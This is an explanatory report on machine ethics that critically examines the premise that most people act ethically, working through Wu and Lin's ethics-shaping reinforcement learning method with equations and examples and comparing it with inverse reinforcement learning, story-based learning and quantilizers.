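# Whether AI ethics frameworks can assume that most people act ethically

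## The assumption that most people act ethically

Some designs for ethical machines use ordinary human behaviour as a model, on the assumption that most people act ethically. Wu and Lin (2018) stated this assumption explicitly in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wrote that most humans behave ethically under normal circumstances, so a machine can learn decent conduct from records of what people do. The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse (2022) rejected the assumption, at least for the treatment of animals, arguing that most people buy factory-farmed products when they can find and afford them.

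This report calls the assumption that most people act ethically the majority premise. The premise can mean several things, some of which could be true while others are false. It also combines a factual claim about what people do with an ethical judgment about whether what they do is right. This imprecision matters more in engineering than in conversation, because a designer who adopts the premise has to turn it into a calculation.

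### Machine ethics and its two main approaches

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour ethically acceptable. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. Their leading example was the driverless train, which was already common at airports when they wrote. Such a train might one day have to "choose" between a track with five workers on it and a track with a child. *Why Machine Ethics?* treats the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents, and sets aside whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent, with free will and intentions of its own.

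*Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, is the source of the usual division of the methods into top-down and bottom-up. Top-down approaches give a machine moral principles to apply, while bottom-up approaches let it learn from examples, feedback or behaviour.

In a top-down design, the designer writes the machine's ethical principles in advance. A principle may be as narrow as a speed limit or as broad as a ban on harming people, and the designer must also decide whether the machine may ever bend it. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines of all kinds, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) observed that a top-down machine behaves predictably because it follows preset guidelines. But broad principles can be hard to define. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) discussed the science-fiction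 writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human being. They noted that finding a general definition of harm for robots remains a great challenge because its meaning varies so much between settings. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands motionless because moving in either direction would make it more likely to break one of its laws, and its human colleagues end up in great danger.

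A bottom-up design avoids the drafting problem because the machine learns from people's judgments or behavior. People can label scenarios as permissible or not, rank a system's answers from better to worse, or be recorded going about their lives. The machine can pick up preferences that nobody has managed to put into words, but it can also learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its examples. Commenting on the comparison with child-rearing, Allen and colleagues noted that the process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings and questioned how reliable it would be for machines. Many designs mix the two approaches, and Tennant and colleagues treat them as the ends of a continuum.

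Bottom-up methods take their standard of good conduct from different sources. A machine learns the judgement of experts if they label its examples, or of members of the public if they rank its answers. If the examples are unsorted records of what people did, no one has judged them, and the designer needs a reason to think that the recorded conduct is mostly good, which the assumption that most people act ethically provides.

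### Reinforcement learning

Wu and Lin designed their method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or robot that selects actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens.

One of their illustrations is a robot that shops in a supermarket. It earns 20 points for bringing a full basket through the checkout and loses 1 point for every second it spends. At each step the robot detects its situation (its position, the basket's contents and any obstacles), takes an action and gains or loses points. At first it makes many mistakes. Over many trips it learns to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation, and it increasingly favours the actions with the highest estimates. The resulting rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called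 its policy.

Rewards in the distant future normally count for less than immediate ones. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the agent learns to make the sum

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 20 points at the checkout are worth about 11 to a robot that is still sixty steps away.

If there is a puddle in the aisle, the robot loses ten points by taking ten seconds to alert a member of staff, and the reward gives it no way to regain them by doing so. A robot that learns well will therefore drive past the puddle every time. It has learned to do what the designer rewarded, which was to collect groceries quickly, so it has not malfunctioned. Wu and Lin's more serious examples have the same structure. An agent whose only goal is to obtain a drug may rob the pharmacy, and one that minimises travelling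 time may pass an injured person without stopping.

### Why designers want the premise

The designer could add a reward for reporting puddles, but would also need one for helping a lost child, one for helping an elderly customer in difficulty, and one for everything else that can happen in a shop. Wu and Lin doubt that anyone could complete such a list, and the designer would still have to put a number on each item, such as how many late baskets would offset helping a lost child. They add that the right response depends on the situation, so a pattern written by hand may stop being valid when circumstances change.

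How serious this is depends on how much freedom the machine has. An article in the magazine Yale Scientific that draws on Wallach's work gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient may refuse medication and can program a response. But once the robot acts more independently, in situations its designers can't predict, they can no longer program its responses in advance.

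A second repair is to record people who do the same job well and let the robot learn from them, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals or reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Wu and Lin find this expensive too. A designer would need many people performing exactly the robot's task but would probably find only a few, and the robot would learn their peculiarities. Human shoppers may also miss the best route.

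There is plenty of footage and other data about people going about their own business, such as walking or shopping in a commercial district. These people aren't doing the robot's task of fetching groceries, but some of them will meet a lost child, and how they respond may be instructive. Nobody has labeled which acts in the data are ethical. If most of what people do is ethical, though, the frequency of an act can stand in for a label, and frequencies take very little computation. Much of the "low cost" in the title of Wu and Lin's paper comes from this substitution.

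### Four readings of the premise

In their abstract Wu and Lin write of the majority of human behaviour, and in their introduction of the majority of humans. These are different claims, and a designer might have at least two others in mind:

- The act reading: most acts are right.
- The person reading: most people usually act rightly.
- The situation reading: in each kind of situation, the commonest act is right.
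- The judgement reading: most people judge rightly what ought to be done, even when they act badly.

The act reading can be true when the person reading is false, and vice versa. In a group of 100 people who each perform the same number of acts, if 49 always act rightly and the other 51 do so 40 per cent of the time, then about 69 per cent of all acts are right, although most people usually act wrongly. If instead 51 people act rightly 60 per cent of the time and the other 49 never do, most people usually act rightly, but about 69 per cent of all acts are wrong.

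The gap between the act reading and the situation reading is a bigger problem for a machine. In a hypothetical town, cameras record a thousand acts in three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Occasions | Act rightly | Act wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a queue | 700 | 690 wait their turn | 10 push in |
| Driving up to a crossing where someone is waiting | 290 | 280 stop | 10 drive on |
| Walking past a person who has collapsed | 10 | 2 stop to help | 8 walk by |

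Of the thousand acts, 972 are right, so the act reading is true. The person reading may well be true too, since the eight people who walked by may also queue politely and stop at crossings. The situation reading is false, because the most common response in this town to someone who has collapsed is to walk by. A machine that took its standard from the most common act in each situation would learn to walk by too.

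This barely affects the overall figure because collapses account for only 1 per cent of the acts. If nobody stopped to help, the share of right acts would be at most one percentage point lower than if everybody did. Rare situations can also have the highest stakes, as this one does.

More data would not correct a bad habit that most people share. Wu and Lin argue that decisions with an ethical side become "clearer and aligned" as the amount of human data grows. That is plausible for individual lapses, because most people in a large sample will not share them. But if the town keeps its habits, a record ten times as long will still show about 80 out of 100 people walking by. The longer record will make the designer's estimate of what people do more precise and the machine more confident in the same bad habit.

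The most common act can be right in every situation even when most acts are wrong, but only if people have more than two options. Suppose that in every situation 40 per cent of people do the right thing, 30 per cent commit one wrong and 30 per cent commit another. The right act is then always the most common, but 60 per cent of all acts are wrong.

Wu and Lin's method compares the machine's policy with a human policy one situation at a time, so it needs something close to the situation reading, but neither of their two formulations makes that claim. The truth of this reading can also depend on how finely the designer divides up situations. If people in the imaginary town stop for a collapsed stranger when nobody else is around but walk by in a crowd, the most common act is right in the first situation and wrong in the second. If the designer classifies every case as "walking along a street",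 the data won't show that anyone had collapsed.

The judgement reading calls for a different kind of evidence, such as interviews. The eight who walked by might well say afterwards that they ought to have stopped, which a camera would not show. So this reading can support a design that asks people to rate or rank conduct, but not one that learns only from what they did.

Wu and Lin make the premise easier to defend by qualifying it in two ways. First, they limit their method to ethical decisions that do not depend on the machine's particular task, and they have in mind norms that practically everyone follows, such as helping the injured or not hitting animals while driving. Second, they limit the premise to "normal circumstances", which they do not define. The phrase could exclude wars and panics, which seems fair. It could also exclude any circumstance in which most people behave badly,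 but that would make the premise true by definition and give a designer no information. To be testable, the premise needs a definition of normal circumstances that does not refer to how well people behave in them.

### Fact, morality and the bridge between them

Each of the four readings contains the word "right" or "rightly", so counting alone cannot establish any of them. It helps to consider the parts of the premise separately.

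A factual assumption is a claim about what people do or think, such as "Eight out of ten people in this town walk past someone who has collapsed", and observation can test it. A moral assumption is a claim about what is right or wrong, such as that a passer-by ought to stop, and observation alone cannot settle it. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a moral machine with an image classifier. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is an objective fact, and one can check the classifier's answer against it. Whether objective moral values exist at all is controversial, and even philosophers who believe in them concede that finding out what is permissible is a different kind of task from recognizing a giraffe.

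The third component is a bridge claim, which links the other two. A design like Wu and Lin's requires the bridge claim that what most people do is a sign of what is right.

Someone who already knows that passers-by ought to stop can compare that moral assumption with the count of how many do, and so find out whether the majority premise holds for that situation, without needing the bridge claim. A designer who wants to learn what is right from the records has the count but not the moral assumption, and must use the bridge claim to derive it. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what is right in each situation, but this also means that nobody has an independent standard for noticing when the bridge claim gives the wrong answer.

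A bottom-up design still relies on a moral assumption. It replaces a long list of specific assumptions, which critics could dispute one by one, with the general claim that most people act ethically. That claim is easy to overlook because the program itself contains only frequencies.

Allen and colleagues anticipated a version of this complaint. They wrote that some philosophers will think that bringing psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They answered that it would be premature to pursue machine ethics independently of the facts of human psychology, since emotional reactions, for example, may turn out to be a crucial part of normal moral development. That seems right, but it is a weaker position than the bridge claim, because facts about people can bear on ethics even if the majority's conduct doesn't indicate what is right. They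 also describe a test in which a judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, and tries to pick out the machine. They mention a worry that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. In the imaginary town, a machine that walked past people who had collapsed could pass this test.

The disagreement over factory farming fits this scheme. Wu and Lin can accept every fact about what people buy, so meat sales figures cannot settle the disagreement. Singer and Tse assume that factory farming is wrong, and if they are right, the bridge claim fails for one of the most common things people do. A defender of the majority premise can contest that moral assumption or narrow the bridge claim so that it no longer covers the treatment of animals.

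## How ethics shaping learns from ordinary behaviour

Wu and Lin's method builds the bridge claim from what people do to what is right into a calculation that runs while the machine trains. The designer writes a reward that covers only the task, as with the supermarket robot. The method then uses records of people's everyday behaviour to estimate how people act in each situation. When the robot's behaviour differs enough from that estimate, the program adds a bonus or a penalty to the task reward.

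If $R(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F(s,a)$ is the bonus or penalty, the robot trains on the sum

$$R(s,a) + F(s,a)$$

Programmers call adding extra rewards like these "reward shaping", and they usually do it to speed up learning. In ethics shaping, the extra rewards are also meant to change what the robot ends up doing.

The robot's side of the comparison comes from its estimates of the points that each action will eventually bring, written $Q(s,a)$, which it corrects after every step. Wu and Lin convert these numbers into a policy with the formula

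$$P_R(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates. The constant $T$ controls how strongly the robot prefers the best-looking action.

### Estimating a human policy

Each human record pairs a situation with what somebody did in it. Wu and Lin require the records to cover a mixture of activities, because if everyone on record were hurrying to catch a train, haste would look like a universal norm. They expect this variety to shrink the biases from any one goal and make the shared rules of conduct easier to detect.

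Ethics shaping counts each recorded act as a vote for that act because, Wu and Lin argue, people usually regard what they choose to do as better than the alternatives. The same is true of someone who pushes into a queue, so the votes are evidence of what is ethical only if most people act ethically.

The votes become a human policy through the paper's fifth equation:

$$P_H(a\mid s)\;\propto\; C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

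Here $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that Wu and Lin call the confidence level of human feedback. They set it to 0.95 in all their experiments. The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand sides for all available actions are scaled to add up to 1.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues had derived this formula for a different purpose in *Policy Shaping* (2013). In their set-up, a person watches a program learn and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". The score is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and $C$ is the chance that a label agrees with the best policy. They assume that the person knows the best action, and that errors arise between what the person means and what the program observes. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on the same algorithm,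 also defines $C$ as the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct.

Passers-by on a recording don't label actions as right or wrong. Wu and Lin make up for the missing "wrong" labels by shifting the scores in each situation so that they average zero. If 51 people did one thing and 49 did another, the scores become +1 and −1. The less common act gets a negative score, as though observers had on balance marked it wrong, although nobody objected to it.

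The meaning of $C$ changes too. If there are two possible actions, with no prior reason to favour either, and each person independently picks the best one with probability $C$, the formula gives the correct probability that an action is the best one. Setting $C$ to 0.95 therefore quantifies the majority premise by assuming that each person has a 95 per cent chance of doing the right thing in every situation. Wu and Lin do not estimate this number from data. They explain that they want to focus on how much ethics shaping can influence a learner.

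### How a bare majority becomes near-unanimity

To compare two actions $a$ and $b$, one can divide one probability by the other, which leaves

$$\frac{P_H(a\mid s)}{P_H(b\mid s)}=\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}-\Delta_{s,b}}$$

With $C = 0.95$, the fraction in brackets is 19, so each additional person in $a$'s lead over $b$ multiplies the odds by 19. Shifting the scores to an average of zero doesn't change this, because it moves both scores by the same amount.

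The figures in this example are illustrative, because Wu and Lin do not work through a close split. Suppose 100 people come across a spill on a shop floor, and 51 walk round it while 49 tell a member of staff. Walking round it leads by two, so the odds in its favour are 19 squared, or 361 to 1. The estimated human policy gives walking round the spill a probability of 99.7 per cent and reporting it 0.3 per cent, even though almost half the people reported it.

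| People choosing each action | Lead | Odds from the formula | Actual share of the rarer action | Estimated share of the rarer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 361 to 1 | 0% | 0.28% |
| 51 and 49 | 2 | 361 to 1 | 49% | 0.28% |
| 8 and 2 | 6 | 47 million to 1 | 20% | 0.000002% |
| 510 and 490 | 20 | about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 | 49% | practically 0% |

The estimate depends only on the lead, which is how many more people chose one action than the other. Two people who agree therefore produce the same estimate as 100 people split 51 to 49. If a crowd keeps splitting in the same uneven proportion, a longer record widens the lead and makes the estimate more extreme. The row with eight and two matches the response to a collapse in the imaginary town, where the formula would give stopping to help a probability of one in 47 million.

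A more cautious value of $C$ doesn't remove the problem, but it takes more people to produce it. With $C = 0.6$, each extra person multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a split of 51 to 49 gives reporting the spill a probability of about 31 per cent. At 510 to 490, the probability is 0.03 per cent.

This happens because Wu and Lin define $P_H(a\mid s)$ as the probability that an action is the best one, but then use it as the probability that a person would take the action. The two can be very different. If people chose the best action 95 per cent of the time, a lead of two would be good evidence of which action was best, even in a crowd of 100. But such a crowd would almost never split 51 to 49, so a split that close is strong evidence that the 95 per cent assumption is false in that situation. The calculation leaves out this evidence because the designer fixes $C$ in advance.

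The amplification is useful. If 95 people in 100 stop for a lost child, a robot that copied the raw frequencies would ignore one lost child in twenty, but the formula filters out these lapses almost completely.

The formula causes trouble when people divide for innocent reasons. Suppose half of all shoppers pass a display on the left and half on the right. Among 100 recorded shoppers, chance alone will give one side a lead of two or more about 92 per cent of the time, and the estimated policy will then make the other side look extremely rare. This undercuts the reason for gathering people with diverse goals. Even if their differing habits cancel out, the formula turns the resulting near-even split into near-certainty about one option.

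Griffith and colleagues faced a related difficulty, because their formula assumes that the person giving feedback has a single best action in mind for each situation. They tested it on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, where some situations have several equally good moves. They deducted ten points from all but one of these moves to preserve the assumption.

### The shaping reward

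The size of the bonus or penalty depends on how far the robot's policy is from the human policy. Wu and Lin measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D(s)=\sum_a P_R(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{P_R(a\mid s)}{P_H(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is a weighted average of logarithms. Each logarithm is of the robot's probability of taking an action divided by the human policy's probability of taking it, and its weight is the robot's probability. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. The divergence is large when the robot is fairly likely to do something that the human policy makes almost impossible. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number because the weights come from the robot's policy.

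At the start of training, the robot might be equally likely to report the spill or drive round it. Its divergence from the actual shares of 49 and 51 per cent would then be 0.0002, so it would be behaving almost exactly as the people did, but its divergence from the estimated human policy would be 2.25, more than ten thousand times as large.

The paper's sixth equation then sets the shaping reward:

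$$F(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D(s) & \text{if } P_R(a\mid s)>P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\[2pt] +c_p D(s) & \text{if } P_R(a\mid s)<P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The three cases are:

- A penalty, if the robot is likelier than people to take an action that people almost never take. Wu and Lin mention cutting in line and hurting people.
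- A bonus, if the robot is less likely than people to take an action that people nearly always take, such as attending to someone with severe injuries.
- No change in any other case, since they see either no ethical issue or no disagreement.

The designer sets the weight of penalties and bonuses with the constants $c_n$ and $c_p$. Wu and Lin recommend a threshold $\tau_n$ close to zero and a high threshold $\tau_p$, but give no values for either.

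Suppose the designer sets the thresholds to 1 and 95 per cent. After the split of 51 to 49, the untrained robot loses $2.25\,c_n$ points for reporting the spill and gains $2.25\,c_p$ for driving on. If one of the 51 had reported it instead, the split would have been even and the robot would have received neither a penalty nor a bonus. If two had, the robot would have received the bonus for reporting and the penalty for driving on. A stricter threshold barely helps, because even with $\tau_n$ at 0.1 per cent, a lead of three is enough to trigger the penalty.

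The strength of the signal also depends on how much footage the designer has. With 510 people against 490, the same robot's divergence rises from 2.25 to almost 29, although people agree no more than before. There is less footage of rare situations, so they tend to produce weaker bonuses and penalties than common ones, however much is at stake.

A designer could avoid much of this by using the plain shares as the human policy. The thresholds would then give the robot a bonus only for what nearly everyone does and a penalty only for what hardly anyone does. This fits Wu and Lin's verbal description better than their formula. It also assumes less about people, only that what nearly everyone does is right. The robot would still pick up any bad habit that nearly everyone shared. In the imaginary town, where two people in ten stopped, the robot would get neither a bonus nor a penalty for stopping,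 and its task reward would keep it moving.

Under the published formula, the most common act earns the bonus and the alternatives incur the penalty once it leads by a few people. It does not need a majority. If 40 people do one thing and 30 do each of two others, the formula gives odds of about 6 trillion to 1 in favour of the most common act over either alternative.

The method therefore needs the situation reading of the majority premise, not just the act reading. In the imaginary town, ethics shaping would penalise a robot for stopping to help someone who had collapsed.

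### Why Wu and Lin prefer it to inverse reinforcement learning

Wu and Lin note that it is costly to find people who do the robot's exact job. They also cite two objections that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz raised in 2017 against inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers its goals from people's behaviour. The robot may inherit people's unethical biases, and it may fail to learn norms that depend on what happened earlier.

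Ethics shaping has one clear advantage in dealing with bias. A robot that learns its whole goal from human examples needs people who are both competent and ethical. In ethics shaping, the robot learns competence from the task reward, so it does not matter if the people are clumsy or inefficient. On ethical bias, Wu and Lin reply that the human policy will pick out the ethical decisions because most people obey a universal ethical code. This reply assumes that most people do not share the bias.

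Wu and Lin suggest handling changes in norms by keeping a queue of observations for each situation and updating the human policy as new observations arrive. When a norm disappears from people's behaviour, the bonuses and penalties that enforced it disappear too. This partly answers the criticism by Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, that ethics shaping has not addressed long-term adaptation and that a change in social norms would probably require a new dataset and retraining.

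But a norm can also depend on earlier events without changing. Whether someone ought to hand over a book may depend on whether they borrowed it last week. A queue of recent observations doesn't help unless the robot's description of the situation includes the loan. Wu and Lin report that Arnold and his colleagues had made an exception for cases where the description includes enough of the history. The proposal therefore seems to solve a different problem from the one Arnold and his colleagues raised.

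According to Chaput and colleagues, another practical benefit is that a designer who moves on to a new task needs to rewrite only the task reward, because the ethical part of the reward hardly depends on the task.

### The three simulations

Wu and Lin tested the method on three small simulated tasks. In each, they trained a robot or car with the same learning algorithm, once with ethics shaping and once without, and plotted its performance against the number of attempts. For both versions, they report the best performance they found after adjusting the learning settings, including $c_n$ and $c_p$ for the version with shaping.

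#### Grab a Milk

A robot starts in one corner of a room of 10 by 10 squares and has to reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. There are 16 babies in the room, five of whom are crying. The robot comforts a crying baby if it enters the baby's square, but hurts a quiet one. Neither affects the task reward, so the 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, tie for the highest score.

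The "human" data came from a program that moved simulated people around the room at random, subject to two rules. They should not walk over quiet babies, and they should comfort a crying baby when next to one. They followed each rule with a probability of 0.95.

With ethics shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly as it did without shaping. Wu and Lin averaged the counts of babies over 1,000 runs and the learning speed over 150. The robot also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The simulated people reacted to a crying baby only when they were next to it. The bonus for comforting a baby also raised the robot's estimates for the squares leading to that baby, so the robot could learn a route past several crying babies. Wu and Lin present this as an advantage over directly imitating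 people.

The result is some evidence that close splits need not ruin the method. In empty parts of the room, the random walkers would have gone in all directions about equally often, so the formula should have turned chance differences into strong preferences. The robot still found the milk without a significant delay. Wu and Lin do not state how many human steps they simulated, so it is hard to tell how hard a test this was.

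The robot's learning was also limited to which squares to enter or avoid in that particular room, because its only information about its situation was its position on the grid. If someone had moved a baby after training, the robot could not have detected the change.

#### Driving and Avoiding

In the second task, a car on a busy road can go straight on or steer into the lane on either side. It loses 20 points for a collision with another car and gains half a point for driving straight. Badly injured cats sometimes lie in the road, and the task reward does not penalise hitting them. Wu and Lin explain that the cats stand in for other beings, such as people injured in car accidents. Unlike the robot in the room, the car detects how far away the nearest cat and the nearest car are, both in its own lane and in the lanes beside it, so what it learns can apply wherever a cat appears.

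Wu and Lin's simulated drivers followed a rule that put avoiding cats first and avoiding collisions second, with some randomness added. Over 150 runs, the car with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats than the car without it, with no significant difference in collisions or in total task reward.

That rule ranks sparing a cat above avoiding a crash with another car, which is a substantial moral assumption. Such a crash may endanger several people, and many real drivers might choose differently. The ranking is easier to defend if the cat stands in for an injured person, but then the rule is little help in deciding how a machine should treat cats.

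#### Driving and Rescuing

The third task uses the same kind of road, but replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in the traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding a cat, because there is usually more than one way to avoid a cat, but the car can reach a trapped person only by driving towards them. The car with ethics shaping rescued significantly more people than the car without it. Averaged over 150 runs, it had about as many collisions and collected slightly less task reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

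In all three tasks, the machine received the penalties while it was still learning, so it also committed fewer unethical acts during training. That would matter for a machine that has to learn among real people.

### Who supplied the ethics

None of these experiments used data from real people. Wu and Lin defined what counted as ethical in each task, simulated people who mostly complied, and checked whether the machine could recover the rules from their movements. In Grab a Milk, the simulated people followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, which is also the value of $C$, so they were about as reliable as the formula assumes.

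In one of the two driving tasks, the car learned to keep away from living beings in the road, and in the other it learned to drive straight at them. The designer's reward did not depend on these beings in either task, so the difference came from the simulated drivers. If those drivers had aimed for the cats, the same calculation would have given the car a bonus for hitting them.

In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) list ethics shaping among the methods in which the designer, developer or researcher decides what is ethical. This describes the experiments accurately, even though ethics shaping is supposed to learn from the majority. They also found that studies in this field generally compare an ethical system with one that makes no attempt at ethics, and seldom with a rival approach. Wu and Lin did the same. They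 did not run inverse reinforcement learning on the three tasks, so their case for preferring ethics shaping rests on argument rather than experimental results.

The simulations support the claim that if the most common act in each recorded situation is right, a machine can learn to act rightly while still doing its job nearly as well as before, and can sometimes do better than the people it learned from. They cannot show that records of real people would meet this condition, because the simulated people were designed to meet it.

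Chaput and colleagues doubt that a real dataset would show mostly ethical behaviour, because people sometimes drive too fast and put others' lives at risk, or act out of spite or jealousy. They think an outsider, such as a regulator, an ethicist or a concerned citizen, would have to examine and understand the data before anyone could call it suitable. This would be tedious and expensive for a large dataset, and the inspector would still need an independent standard for judging the behaviour.

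## Other designs that draw on human conduct

Ethics shaping uses the most common act in each situation as its standard. Other designs learn instead from the goals behind people's actions, the stories people tell, the range of things a person might do, or the conduct of a selected group. None of them relies on the majority premise as Wu and Lin stated it, but each relies on some other assumption about people.

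### Inferring what people want

Engineers can train a program to copy people's behaviour directly, which is called behavioural cloning, or they can try to infer the reward behind that behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), cloning typically scores a program on how well it predicts people's actions, while the inverse approach accounts for the reward that builds up over a whole course of action.

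This inference requires a model of how people's goals lead to their choices. A common model applies the formula for the robot's policy in ethics shaping to people, so that $P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is how much the person values taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including its later effects. The constant $\beta$, which replaces $1/T$, represents how reliably people choose what they value more. The program searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

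In the imaginary town where eight in ten people walk past someone who has collapsed, the odds of walking past are 4 to 1. The formula implies that people value walking on more than stopping, by $\ln 4/\beta$, or about 1.4 points if $\beta$ is 1. Some of the eight may have wanted to help but panicked, or assumed that somebody else had called an ambulance. The model can't represent these cases because it treats departures from people's goals as random, so for any positive $\beta$ the most common act is the one people value most. Several goals can also explain the same behaviour.

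Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has replied to the worry that a machine that learns from human conduct would pick up people's vices. He argues that a machine can learn what people want without copying what they do, just as criminologists can study crime without becoming criminals. One of his examples is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine that observed him should learn that he wants to educate his children and look for a way to help that doesn't harm anyone else.

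This is a good reply to the charge of copying. In the imaginary town, the person on the ground presumably wants help far more than the passers-by want to save a minute. A machine that served all of them would stop, even though most people don't. But the aim of serving all of them doesn't come from the records of behaviour. The designer has to add a moral assumption about whose wants count and how to weigh them against each other, and must also decide what to do about cruel wants. Russell's approach assumes that people's choices are good evidence of what they want, which is weaker than assuming that they act ethically, but it gets much of its ethics from the rule for combining those wants.

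Machine ethics researchers have often used the method differently. Vishwanath and colleagues describe designs in which an expert demonstrates an ethical policy and the machine infers the reward behind it, so the designer has to trust the expert's conduct. They also found studies of norm learning that seemed more about preferences than ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learns to cook meals its owner will like.

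### Learning from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed stories as a different source in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Their method starts with many short stories about an everyday task, such as collecting a prescription from a pharmacy. A program combines the stories into a map of the usual events and their order. The machine then earns rewards for actions that follow the map. Stealing the medicine might be the quickest way to get it, but the machine earns more by waiting its turn and paying, as the characters do.

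Riedl and Harrison assume that a culture's stories reflect its values. This doesn't require most people to behave well, because writers choose what happens in their stories. If the residents of the imaginary town wrote stories about a walker who comes across someone who has collapsed, many might have the walker stop. The stories could then reveal a standard that footage from street cameras would not show, so this design is closer to the judgement reading of the majority premise than to the act reading.

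The choice of stories matters a great deal, though. Crime novels contain plenty of theft, so a program that learned from them would need a way to tell which characters to imitate. Simple accounts of a trip to the pharmacy avoid that problem, but few mention a lost child, so they offer little help with the unforeseen situations that made designers turn to human behaviour. And if a culture's values are bad, a program may learn them very effectively from its stories.

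### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to limit the harm from a badly specified goal. Her abstract gives the example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause the crash if that were the most profitable action. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10 per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

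Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$, and let $q$ be the fraction from which the quantilizer chooses. It discards the other actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, by a factor of at most $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is a harm that the designer left out of the score, and it is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q_q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the human distribution.

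For example, suppose one in 100,000 trades a human trader might make would cause a crash costing $1 billion. The expected harm from a human trade is then $10,000. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 per cent of trades has an expected harm of at most $100,000, and one that chooses from the top 1 per cent has an expected harm of at most $1 million. If the most profitable trade is one that causes the crash, a maximiser makes that trade every time, at a cost of $1 billion.

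The limit is much less useful when people often do the harmful thing. In the imaginary town, a robot that scores actions by speed would rank walking past above stopping. Since 80 per cent of the human actions are walking past, every action in the top 10 per cent would be walking past. The quantilizer would never stop, so it would behave worse than the people it learned from.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, stated what the designer must assume about people. He divided performance into the reward that the designer wrote down, $U$, and everything the designer left out, $I$. The human demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if

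$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[I(a)]\ge -k$$

which means that what the designer left out costs at most $k$ points on average when people act. If the omissions are never beneficial, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected written reward minus $k/q$. With $k=2$ and $q=0.1$, the omissions cost it at most 20 points.

This assumption differs from the act reading because it depends on how much harm people do, not on how often they act rightly. It could hold for people who do something slightly wrong most of the time, and it could fail for people who act rightly 999 times in 1,000 if the remaining act were a catastrophe.

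*When to use quantilization* explains the condition with the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This is reasonable for mistakes that people recognise, but if nearly everyone has a bad habit and regards it as normal, the designer may not think to penalise it.

Carey also showed that the guarantee weakens if the designer may have left out benefits as well as harms. A large benefit from some human actions can then offset a large harm from others in the average. If the omitted benefit of an action can be as much as $c$ points, the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$, or $9c$ when $q$ is 0.1. If there is no limit on the omitted benefits or harms, only exact imitation of the human distribution has a guarantee.

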